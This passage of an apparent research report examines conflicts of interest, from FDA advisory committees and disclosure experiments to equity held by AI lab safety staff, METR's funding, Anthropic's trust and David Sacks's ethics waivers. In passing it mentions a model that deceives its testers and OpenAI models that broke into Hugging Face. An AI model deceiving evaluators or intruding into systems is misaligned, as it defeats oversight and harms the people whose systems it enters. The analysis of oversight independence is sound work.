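Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies published up to 2022 and found mixed evidence on whether financial ties were associated with members' votes. The evidence on members of the public who testified was much more consistent. Those with financial ties had between 3 and 6.1 times the odds of speaking in a product's favour. Lurie's team counted 47 occasions on which a sponsor had flown a speaker in. But a company chooses whom to help and is unlikely to pay for a critic to attend, so the higher odds may not mean that the money changed what speakers said. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, later examined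 how common company funding was among the groups behind the committees' patient and consumer members, but did not study whether it affected votes.

### Sponsored research

Researchers have studied the effect of company money on drug trials much more than its effect on advice. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that a drug or device worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

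The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard tests of method, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. The bias may therefore come from choices the standard tests do not cover, such as what to compare a drug with and how to describe the findings. Companies may also prefer to sponsor trials they expect to succeed.

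The review is least informative about harms, which matter most for safety advice. It found only four papers that compared reported harms, and their combined result was too uncertain to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

Sponsorship also differs from an author's own shares because a sponsor can control the research. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor in only one of them. Owning shares gives a professor a personal reason to want a good result, but not control of the data. A company can also pay for a trial whose investigators own none of its shares, as Genentech did with GUSTO, the trial of its clot-dissolving drug.

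A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, covered 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funding. They also favoured the sponsor more often when an author worked for industry. Some of those authors probably owned shares in their employers, but the study cannot separate the effect of shares from that of a salary or the company's control.

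Most of this evidence is about tests on patients. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (2013) notes that less is known about industry funding of basic research, the kind of research the recombinant DNA rules mostly covered.

### The jars of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the procedure. The experimenters divided 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University into estimators and advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, an adviser wrote a suggested value, which an estimator read before guessing.

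Estimators could earn $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were more than $5 out. Some advisers earned on the same scale, so they wanted accurate guesses. The rest earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50, and so had a conflict of interest. In about half of the conflicted sessions, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator that the adviser earned more for high estimates. In the others, the estimator got no warning.

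Every adviser also made a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The experimenters could therefore measure exaggeration by subtracting the private estimate from the one the adviser suggested. At the end, they picked one of the six rounds at random and paid everyone for that round.

| Average | Adviser wants accuracy | Adviser wants a high estimate, undisclosed | Adviser wants a high estimate, disclosed |
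|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested value | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Adviser's exaggeration | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators seem to have trusted the suggestions less, but not by enough to offset the increase. The average suggestion rose by $4.00, while the gap between the suggestion and the estimator's guess grew by less than $2.50. Estimators' errors increased by about $1.55, which was very unlikely to be chance. They also earned less and their advisers earned more, though both differences fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

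The experimenters offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects people to discount a suggestion may exaggerate it to compensate. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience, because misleading someone seems fairer once that person has been warned.

Estimators may have adjusted too little because it is hard to ignore a number once you have heard it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting a figure that was 50% too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers. Warning the students that someone was trying to push their answers up or down made no significant difference.

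A weakness of the coin experiment is that students tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average. An inflated suggestion was therefore sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one, so an estimator who sensibly discounted it might have moved away from the right answer. The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off.

Cain and his colleagues corrected this in an experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers knew the prices of comparable homes, and each worked with the same estimator for all four rounds. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly,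 which tended to make their guesses more accurate. But Cain reports that disclosure still had similar effects on what people earned.

### Would disclosure work better outside the laboratory?

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) again found, in later experiments, that disclosure could make advisers' advice more biased, both because they deliberately exaggerated and because disclosure eased their consciences.

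Other experimenters have reached more favourable results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduced the harmful effects in some experiments. They argue that disclosure looks best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This is a reasonable objection, because a shareholder who underestimates a danger may sincerely believe what he says. (Cain was also defending his own earlier finding, which gave him a stake of a different kind.)

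The coin experiment was artificial too. Its advisers were anonymous students with no reputation to lose, and each estimator heard only one suggestion per jar. A scientist on a committee speaks in front of colleagues who can contradict him, so blatant exaggeration would be riskier. But the coins had a known value, which the experimenters announced after each of the last three rounds, and this feedback did not noticeably help the estimators. A government that takes advice about a new hazard may wait years to learn whether the advice was right.

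Disclosure alone may change little, judging by the FDA's experience. From 2002 the agency required officials to read out more detail about advisory committee members' interests at meetings on particular products. Officials almost always complied, but Lurie and colleagues found little change in how often members had conflicts or stepped aside. The researchers did not test whether the new disclosures changed members' votes or how much weight anyone gave those votes.

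### Are the best experts the ones with ties?

Companies want to hire people who know a subject well, so a committee that excludes everyone with ties may lose its best members. This also makes the voting studies harder to interpret. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper on FDA committees, points out that ties may be correlated with expertise. If members with ties vote differently, it may be because they know more.

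Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, tested this argument on the FDA's drug committees. Using the agency's narrow measure of conflicts, they found that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but using a broader measure, they found that such members were less likely to. Members' characteristics, such as expertise, explained their votes better than either measure did.

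They also examined an act of Congress that effectively kept conflicted members off the committees. Members' average expertise fell sharply, and members became more likely to vote for approval. If money had been the main reason for votes in favour, approval should have become less likely. This is the best evidence in this section that excluding conflicted members has a drawback. But it is hard to rule out the effect of other changes over the same period, such as better drugs, and a higher rate of approval does not show that the new committees made worse decisions.

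An earlier analysis by the same two researchers tried to measure the quality of the advice. Policy & Medicine reports that recommendations from committees with conflicted members agreed more often with the FDA's final decisions and with stock market predictions. Neither is a very good test of quality, because the agency made its decisions after hearing the committees, and investors try to predict whether it will approve a drug rather than judge whether it should. A better test would be whether the approved drugs later proved safe and effective.

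Some evidence also suggests that committees could manage with fewer conflicted members. Among the 16 committees in Lurie's study, members declared a conflict on 10% to 51% of their appearances, and for seven committees the figure was 20% or less. Lurie's team thought this showed that the agency could assemble panels largely free of conflicts if it tried. They did not compare the panels' expertise, though, and their argument is less convincing for a new field with few experts.

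Others object that rules about money miss more important motives, such as reputation, ideology and the wish to keep a research grant. The history of the RAC gives some support to this objection, because scientists were impatient with safety rules before they had companies. The votes for competitors' drugs may also reflect a general attitude to industry. But none of these studies measured the effect of reputation, ideology or public grants, so they cannot show that any of these motives sways advisers more than money does. Even if one does, an adviser who already wants looser rules does not become more impartial by owning shares that would gain from them.

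### What remedy does the evidence support?

None of these studies isolates the effect of equity on advice about a new technology's hazards. Lurie's team recorded investments separately, finding that they made up 30% of the interests committee members disclosed in detail, but combined them with consulting and grants when analyzing votes. FDA advisers also usually had trial results, whereas the RAC had very little data in 1976. Bias might matter more when there is less evidence, but that is a guess.

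The evidence gives little support to relying on disclosure alone. Don Moore, one of the experimenters, said in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that people should "look more at eliminating" conflicts. The evidence for banning every tie is also weak. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike", and removing conflicted members rarely changed a result and may have deprived the committees of expertise.

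The best-supported remedy is to bar advisers from voting if they have a large stake in an interested company or an exclusive tie to one, but let them give evidence and answer questions. The committee can then draw on their knowledge while members without those interests make the decision. On a committee that sets safety rules for a whole industry, the restriction should probably cover anyone with substantial shares in that industry, whether in one company or several. The FDA studies didn't test this broader restriction, but the reason for it is the same.

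Officials would still need disclosure to know whom to exclude. Publishing the interests would also let outsiders check whether the rules were working. Lurie's team asked the FDA for the advisers' disclosure forms, but the agency refused, so the researchers had to rely on what officials had read aloud at the meetings.

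## Which people who check AI labs for safety have a stake in them?

Many of the people who check AI models for danger work for the companies that build them, which pay them partly in shares. When Anthropic, a leading AI lab, listed on the stock market in November 2026, one of its senior safety researchers was worth about $20 billion. METR, a prominent outside evaluator, says it takes no money from the labs, but a critic alleges that it depends on donors whose wealth rises with Anthropic's share price. Anthropic also has a group of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in it, but founders and employees who do have one set some of the limits on the trustees' power.

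### Safety staff paid in shares

A lab usually promises new employees shares that vest, or become theirs, in instalments. Anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested shares. Vested shares can be hard to sell while a company is private, but sometimes the company arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reported that some Anthropic employees had sold part of their holdings privately before the listing. After a listing there is usually a lock-up, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* defines as an agreement not to sell shares for a fixed period.

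A safety researcher with unvested shares can lose them if she resigns in protest or is dismissed. Once her shares vest, she loses money if she says anything that lowers their price before she sells them.

Suppose an employee owns 0.01% of a company worth $1 trillion. Her shares are worth $100 million, and if she reports a danger that lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $5 million. Few employees own that much. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) expected the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires. Someone with $1 million in shares would lose $50,000 from the same fall.

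Chris Olah is at the other extreme. He co-founded Anthropic and leads its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), citing Forbes, put his wealth at $20 billion at the offer price. If nearly all of that is Anthropic stock, a 5% fall would cost him about $1 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so charities would bear about $800 million of the loss. That makes his personal stake smaller, but he may still care a great deal about what the donated money will achieve.

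### The terms of Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that the price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar promises. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion, in the offering.

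Employees had less freedom to sell. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, early in 2027. To sell the rest, they had to use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require employees to wait at least 30 days after making such a plan before they sell, and Anthropic requires 60 days for many of its staff. Companies usually reserve these plans for senior executives.

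The rules are meant to prevent insider trading. An employee who discovers on Monday that a model has a dangerous flaw cannot decide to sell on Tuesday. An adviser to Anthropic employees also told Business Insider that the plans let executives discuss sensitive matters with staff more openly, which could be good for safety. But the rules do not reduce the conflict of interest. A safety researcher who wanted to divest on the day of the listing could have sold only a tenth of her shares. Once she has a plan, she knows when her next sale will be, so she has a reason to hope that any bad news comes out after it.

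The share price can also move a lot without any safety warning. It closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second, a fall of 9%. In MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the investor Michael Kramer argued that the stock might do badly because insiders would soon be free to sell many more shares. A 5% fall costs an employee the same whether or not the price falls another 9% the next day, although she may reasonably think that her own report will make little difference amid swings of this size.

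### OpenAI's exit terms

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once required departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested, as the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, believing he was giving up shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

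Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

Ordinary vesting penalises people for leaving, whatever they say afterwards, but OpenAI's terms penalised criticism itself. In the earlier example, a researcher with $100 million in equity would lose $5 million if her warning cut the share price by 5%. Under terms like OpenAI's, she could have lost all $100 million even if her warning had no effect on the price. The change in 2024 removed the most objectionable part of the problem, but researchers with equity still have a shareholder's ordinary financial interest in the company.

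### Jacob Coxon and the staff who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had worked there for four months and left two months before his shares would have begun to vest. He told her that he therefore had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

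He owned no Anthropic shares, which is good evidence that he was not trying to raise their value. He still had a financial interest in the subject, because he owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Criticising Anthropic might in principle have helped OpenAI, its main rival. But he criticised both companies, and he suggested that a temporary pause in improving AI models might be necessary, which would not have been good for OpenAI.

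Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* says that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He was not a safety researcher, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His warning was about what the pressure to compete might lead the labs to do later.

The response from inside the company is more useful for judging whether shares keep people quiet. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He wrote this about ten weeks before Anthropic listed on the stock market. If he had the usual employee equity, he was risking more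 than Coxon was. His reply doesn't show how many others said nothing, and Anthropic may tolerate more dissent than other labs.

Employees can also lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. A dismissed employee normally loses both a salary and any unvested shares, so equity gives employees more to lose in such a dispute, even if they never think about the stock market.

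### The dispute over METR

An outside evaluator can criticise an AI lab without offending its own employer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, tests what AI models can do and how they might cause harm. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. Within days Kevin Bass, who writes a newsletter, alleged that METR was not independent of Anthropic at all.

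Bass (2026) argued that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic, because much of the money that supports METR would disappear if Anthropic failed. According to Bass, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and put his shares into his foundation, Good Ventures. Bass wrote that Good Ventures is the main funder of a network of organisations concerned with the dangers of AI, and that METR belongs to this network. Bass called for a congressional investigation.

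Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* said it had not evaluated whether the viral report's claims were true, but it gathered much of the relevant evidence.

| What Bass alleged | What others have reported or said |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, most of its portfolio | Moskovitz says all his Anthropic shares are in his foundation. Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of the company. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets but does not name Anthropic. |
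| METR depends financially on this stock | METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos gives no figure for money from Good Ventures or its partner Coefficient Giving. |
| METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" | METR says it accepts no funding from AI labs. Labs do give it substantial free use of their models. |
| The same donors pay for alarming journalism about AI | Coefficient Giving has awarded $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which says donors do not control its reporting. |

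The first claim is probably close to the truth. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% of the company was worth $7.7 billion. The claim about the payroll is wrong if METR's account of its funding is true. Bass's argument does not support that claim either, because a grant from a foundation that owns shares in a company is not a payment from the company.

The important claim is the second, that METR would suffer if Anthropic's shares fell. Even if Good Ventures does fund METR, the effect of an ordinary fall might be small. Suppose a critical METR report lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%. The foundation's $7.7 billion stake would lose $385 million. If the foundation gives away 5% of its assets each year, its annual grants would shrink by about $19 million. If METR received 2% of those grants, it would lose about $385,000 a year. METR would notice this, but it is about half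 of one per cent of the $71 million it had just raised. (The 5% and the 2% are assumptions, and a collapse of Anthropic would obviously cost far more.)

A donor's wishes could matter more than this arithmetic. A funder who wanted to protect his shares could stop supporting an evaluator that threatened their value. Moskovitz has said there is "no personal benefit" in the arrangement. That addresses the suspicion that he is enriching himself, but it does not entirely remove the conflict, because the foundation can do more of what he wants if Anthropic prospers. However, his public statements do not suggest that he is eager to suppress bad news. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report that Moskovitz had repeatedly worried in public that Anthropic and AI were advancing too quickly for society to control.

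METR says in its conflict policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It also said that it took no money from OpenAI for investigating how that company's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software. The policy is good, but to answer Bass fully, METR would also need to say how much of its income comes from donors who hold shares in a lab, which depends on the donors' finances as well as its own.

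Other ties between METR and the labs are better documented. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a disqualifying conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. None of these ties involves METR staff owning shares, but friendship may influence people as much as a donor's portfolio does, and it is harder to avoid in a small field.

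Gyges also objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This seems more serious than the claim about Moskovitz's shares. Under their September agreement, METR had access to Anthropic's employees and internal transcripts for eight weeks. An evaluator that wants its access renewed has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if none of its funders own shares.

### Evaluators who are paid, and one who sold

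Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators. It announced in September that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Anthropic said it would fund this work directly because it was urgent and important, but that in the long term the money should come "from pooled or government sources". This is a plain conflict of interest, and Anthropic disclosed it. Accenture is large enough to survive without the contract, but the people who run the project presumably want Anthropic to renew it.

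Some evaluators are companies with shareholders. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models perform professional tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Its owners gain if demand for testing grows, whether because labs want good results or because a law requires testing. An evaluator can therefore have a financial reason to favour stricter rules.

In 2024, critics said that Dan Hendrycks stood to profit from SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large AI developers to undergo outside audits. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, and he had helped found Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and securing AI models. He replied that he would divest his shares, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to divest theirs.

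His decision to sell the shares was right, and it cost him an unknown sum. He had supported regulation long before the company existed, so the shares probably weren't the reason for his support. But his opponents had no reason to trust that, and once he promised to sell, people could go back to arguing about the bill. Selling was easier for him than for most founders because his influence came from his position at a non-profit. His challenge to the investors was a less convincing test of motives, since investing in companies is their job. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

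### Trustees and directors without equity

Anthropic has tried to give some control of the company to people who do not profit from it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with regulators before the listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust intended to be "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The stock pays nothing, and the trustees cannot sell it.

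In biotechnology, the people assigned to judge the hazards often could not be replaced by anyone who understood the subject but owned no shares. The trust avoids this difficulty because trustees do not have to assess a model themselves. They can choose directors who will make sure that somebody competent does. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names the trust's chair as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health.

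But the trust's majority is not assured. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who may cast the deciding vote, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to appointing or removing that director. If the founders withhold consent, the trust can rely on only three seats.

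The founders also have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through another special class of stock. This stock carries no right to profits either, but they separately own about 10% of the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people with the largest personal interest in the share price can override trustees who were chosen because they own no shares. The founders could still use this power to protect safety if the trust lost interest in it. But the trustees' lack of equity protects the public only while the founders accept their decisions.

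The trustees' independence also does not extend to the directors they elect. The prospectus lists non-founder directors among the people who could sell shares from the first day of trading. A director who owns shares, however conscientious, is in much the same position as a safety researcher with a large holding. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can only change the directors, who could then decide whether to replace him.

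OpenAI tried a similar idea in 2019, when its non-profit parent created a for-profit company. The non-profit announced that only a minority of its directors could hold financial stakes in the company, and that only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This combination of partial prohibition and recusal resembles the remedy that the studies of drug committees best support.

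The rule did not make the board strong enough to act alone. In November 2023 the directors, who held no equity, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The employees held a great deal of equity, and many had been expecting to sell shares in a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion. The crisis put that sale in doubt. They may also have admired Altman or thought the directors had explained themselves badly, so it is impossible to say how much the money mattered.

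In a reorganisation in October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit parent also received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth about $130 billion. Its directors need not own shares themselves, but the value of the charity they run depends heavily on OpenAI's success. Moskovitz's foundation has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

### What the rules require of evaluators

Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators verify that a lab follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods are safe. He compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, however, the evaluators would lack legal powers and would need the lab's permission to stay. CNBC quotes Anthropic as admitting that there are "as yet, no standards" for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

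Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is 308 words long, according to AP, which leaves little room to define "independent". President Trump called it "morally binding". Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said it lacked even the specific guidelines for tests and reports that companies had accepted voluntarily under President Biden.

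A company trying to follow the accord could reasonably call either METR or Accenture independent. METR takes no fee but relies on donors, one of whom may own billions of dollars of Anthropic stock. Accenture takes a fee from the company it evaluates. A useful rule would have to specify whether either arrangement is acceptable, and whether individual evaluators may own shares in the labs.

Proposed legislation would go further by giving government a part in choosing evaluators. Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license "independent verification organisations", which would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on large labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour. Fathom helped to draft a bill based on this idea, which a Democrat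 and a Republican introduced in Congress in July 2026.

In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which creates a framework for such organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bills. A lab that already pays for evaluation may want its competitors to do the same, so their support does not mean the laws are weak. But licensing solves only part of the problem Freedman describes. If a lab can choose among several licensed evaluators and pays the one it picks, each still has a reason to be easier on the lab than its rivals are. To prevent this, the regulator would have to assign evaluators to labs or revoke the licences of lenient ones.

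Financial auditing offers a stricter model for shareholding, though not for fees, since the company being audited still pays the auditors' firm. Accountants who work on the audit of a listed American company may not own any of its shares. Since its listing, Anthropic has therefore had to use auditors who own none of its shares to check its revenue, but federal law does not require the same of people who check whether its models are dangerous.

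### Do shares mute warnings or encourage them?

Critics of the labs make two opposite claims about how money biases the people who assess AI. One, also made about biotechnology, is that shareholders will play down dangers because strict rules or bad publicity would lower the share price. The other, which Bass made and AP reports from other critics, is that warnings make the technology sound powerful, attract investors and help established companies obtain rules that burden their rivals.

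Both could be true, for different kinds of warning. Saying that AI in general may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity could impress an investor, but saying that the company's latest model deceives its testers, and that its engineers do not know how to stop it, is more likely to delay a product or lose a customer. A researcher biased by her shares might therefore speak freely about the future danger and say much less about faults in the model her employer is selling now.

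Anthropic's prospectus offers a small test of the second theory. If talk of catastrophe sold shares, the company had good reason to emphasise it there. According to Mowshowitz, though, Anthropic mentioned the danger to human survival only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. This suggests that Anthropic did not expect such warnings to attract investors, but it is one commentator's interpretation, and investors had already heard the warnings elsewhere for months. They still wanted several times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, so the warnings had evidently not deterred them.

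The labs' own conduct gives more support to the first theory, since OpenAI would have had little reason to threaten departing employees' equity if it thought their criticism would raise the company's value. But Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon fits neither theory well, because he was admitting a weakness in his own employer's preparations. Owning shares should discourage that kind of warning, and a marketing campaign would leave it out.

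## How have governments handled AI advisers who own AI shares?

Governments have mostly let their AI advisers keep some AI investments, as long as they declared them and sold those that most worried officials. The best-documented case is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's "AI and crypto czar" until March 2026. He sold shares in several of the largest AI developers, but he and his firm kept stakes in more than 400 companies connected with AI. The White House gave him written permission to work on AI policy despite those stakes. Britain treated the first chair of its AI testing institute similarly, while the European Union makes its scientific advisers publish their interests.

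### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks worked at PayPal with Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, and in 2017 he started Craft Ventures, which has invested in hundreds of start-ups. After the 2024 election, Trump's team asked him to join the administration. He agreed on condition that he could keep working at Craft, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025). He therefore became an unpaid special government employee, the same status as scientists on federal advisory committees.

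Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft had disposed of more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. In June 2025, Axios (2025) reported that, according to a White House memo, he was selling his interests in AI developers such as Meta and Musk's company xAI. He also gave up his Amazon shares.

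The White House said he had sold or begun to sell over 99% of the holdings that might raise a concern. But The New York Times counted 708 remaining technology investments in his filings, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Both counts can be true because the White House included only the holdings it considered a possible problem. In one waiver, it had classed 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although 41 of the 449 had "AI" in their names.

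Neither count is a good measure of his conflict of interest. Gizmodo pointed out that almost every technology start-up now advertises some use of AI, so many of the 449 may depend very little on AI policy. But the White House classed Palantir, which sells AI systems to businesses, as "software as a service". It also conceded that many of the software companies would probably use AI in future, which is a reason to treat them as AI investments when the adviser is helping to set long-term policy. The filings did not give the value of the remaining stakes, so the public could not tell whether they were worth a few million dollars or a few hundred million.

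A company with no connection to advanced AI when an adviser takes office can also acquire a lab later. Sacks gave up his stake in xAI, but SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026, while Sacks was still czar. An article carried by Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine website, reported in September 2026 that Craft held a stake in SpaceX. If Craft held that stake at the time of the takeover, Sacks regained an interest in a frontier lab without buying anything.

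### The reasoning in the waivers

Sacks needed a waiver because the criminal conflict-of-interest statute would otherwise have barred him from matters that affected his investments. He advised the president directly, not through an advisory committee, so the White House could not use the easier test, which weighs a conflict against the need for the person's expertise. It had to find that his interests were not substantial enough to be likely to affect his work.

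The waiver on cryptocurrency, dated 5 March 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. In ethics law, these are matters such as a regulation for a whole industry, as opposed to a contract or an investigation involving a named company. Sacks could therefore help write rules for every cryptocurrency company, including his own. The waiver did not cover decisions about a single company, but a czar spends most of his time on general policy.

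Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, described the White House's reasoning in a 2025 letter to the Office of Government Ethics. The White House acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments. But it judged his remaining stakes in private cryptocurrency companies "not so substantial" as to affect his service, because they came to less than 3.8% of his investment assets.

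For a very rich adviser, 3.8% can be a lot of money. Sacks is a billionaire, and if his investment assets were worth $1 billion, he could have held almost $38 million in these companies and stayed below 3.8%. The White House could reply that $38 million matters less to a billionaire than to most people, and the Office of Government Ethics does allow agencies to consider a person's other assets. That is reasonable for shares in a large, stable company, but people buy shares in start-ups because a few of them multiply in value. If a holding worth 3.8% of his assets rose tenfold, he would be about 34% richer (9 × 3.8%).

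Warren also objected that nobody outside the government could check the 3.8%, because Sacks's full financial report was confidential. She asked whether the Office of Government Ethics had supported the waiver. According to the waiver, the White House had consulted the office, but the decision belonged to the White House. Trump had dismissed the office's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier.

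### The dispute over whether he benefited

Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers given to David Sacks "sham ethics waivers" in KIOS's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. In a radio report by Allyn (2025), she said they gave Sacks "basically carte blanche" to influence AI policy in ways that might greatly affect his finances.

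Every waiver under this statute protects the recipient from prosecution for something that would otherwise be a crime, so the comparison with a pardon is less damaging than it sounds. Her complaint about the analysis is stronger. A waiver is supposed to record why an official thinks the person's financial interests are unlikely to affect their judgement, and the White House relied on a classification that did not count Palantir as an AI company.

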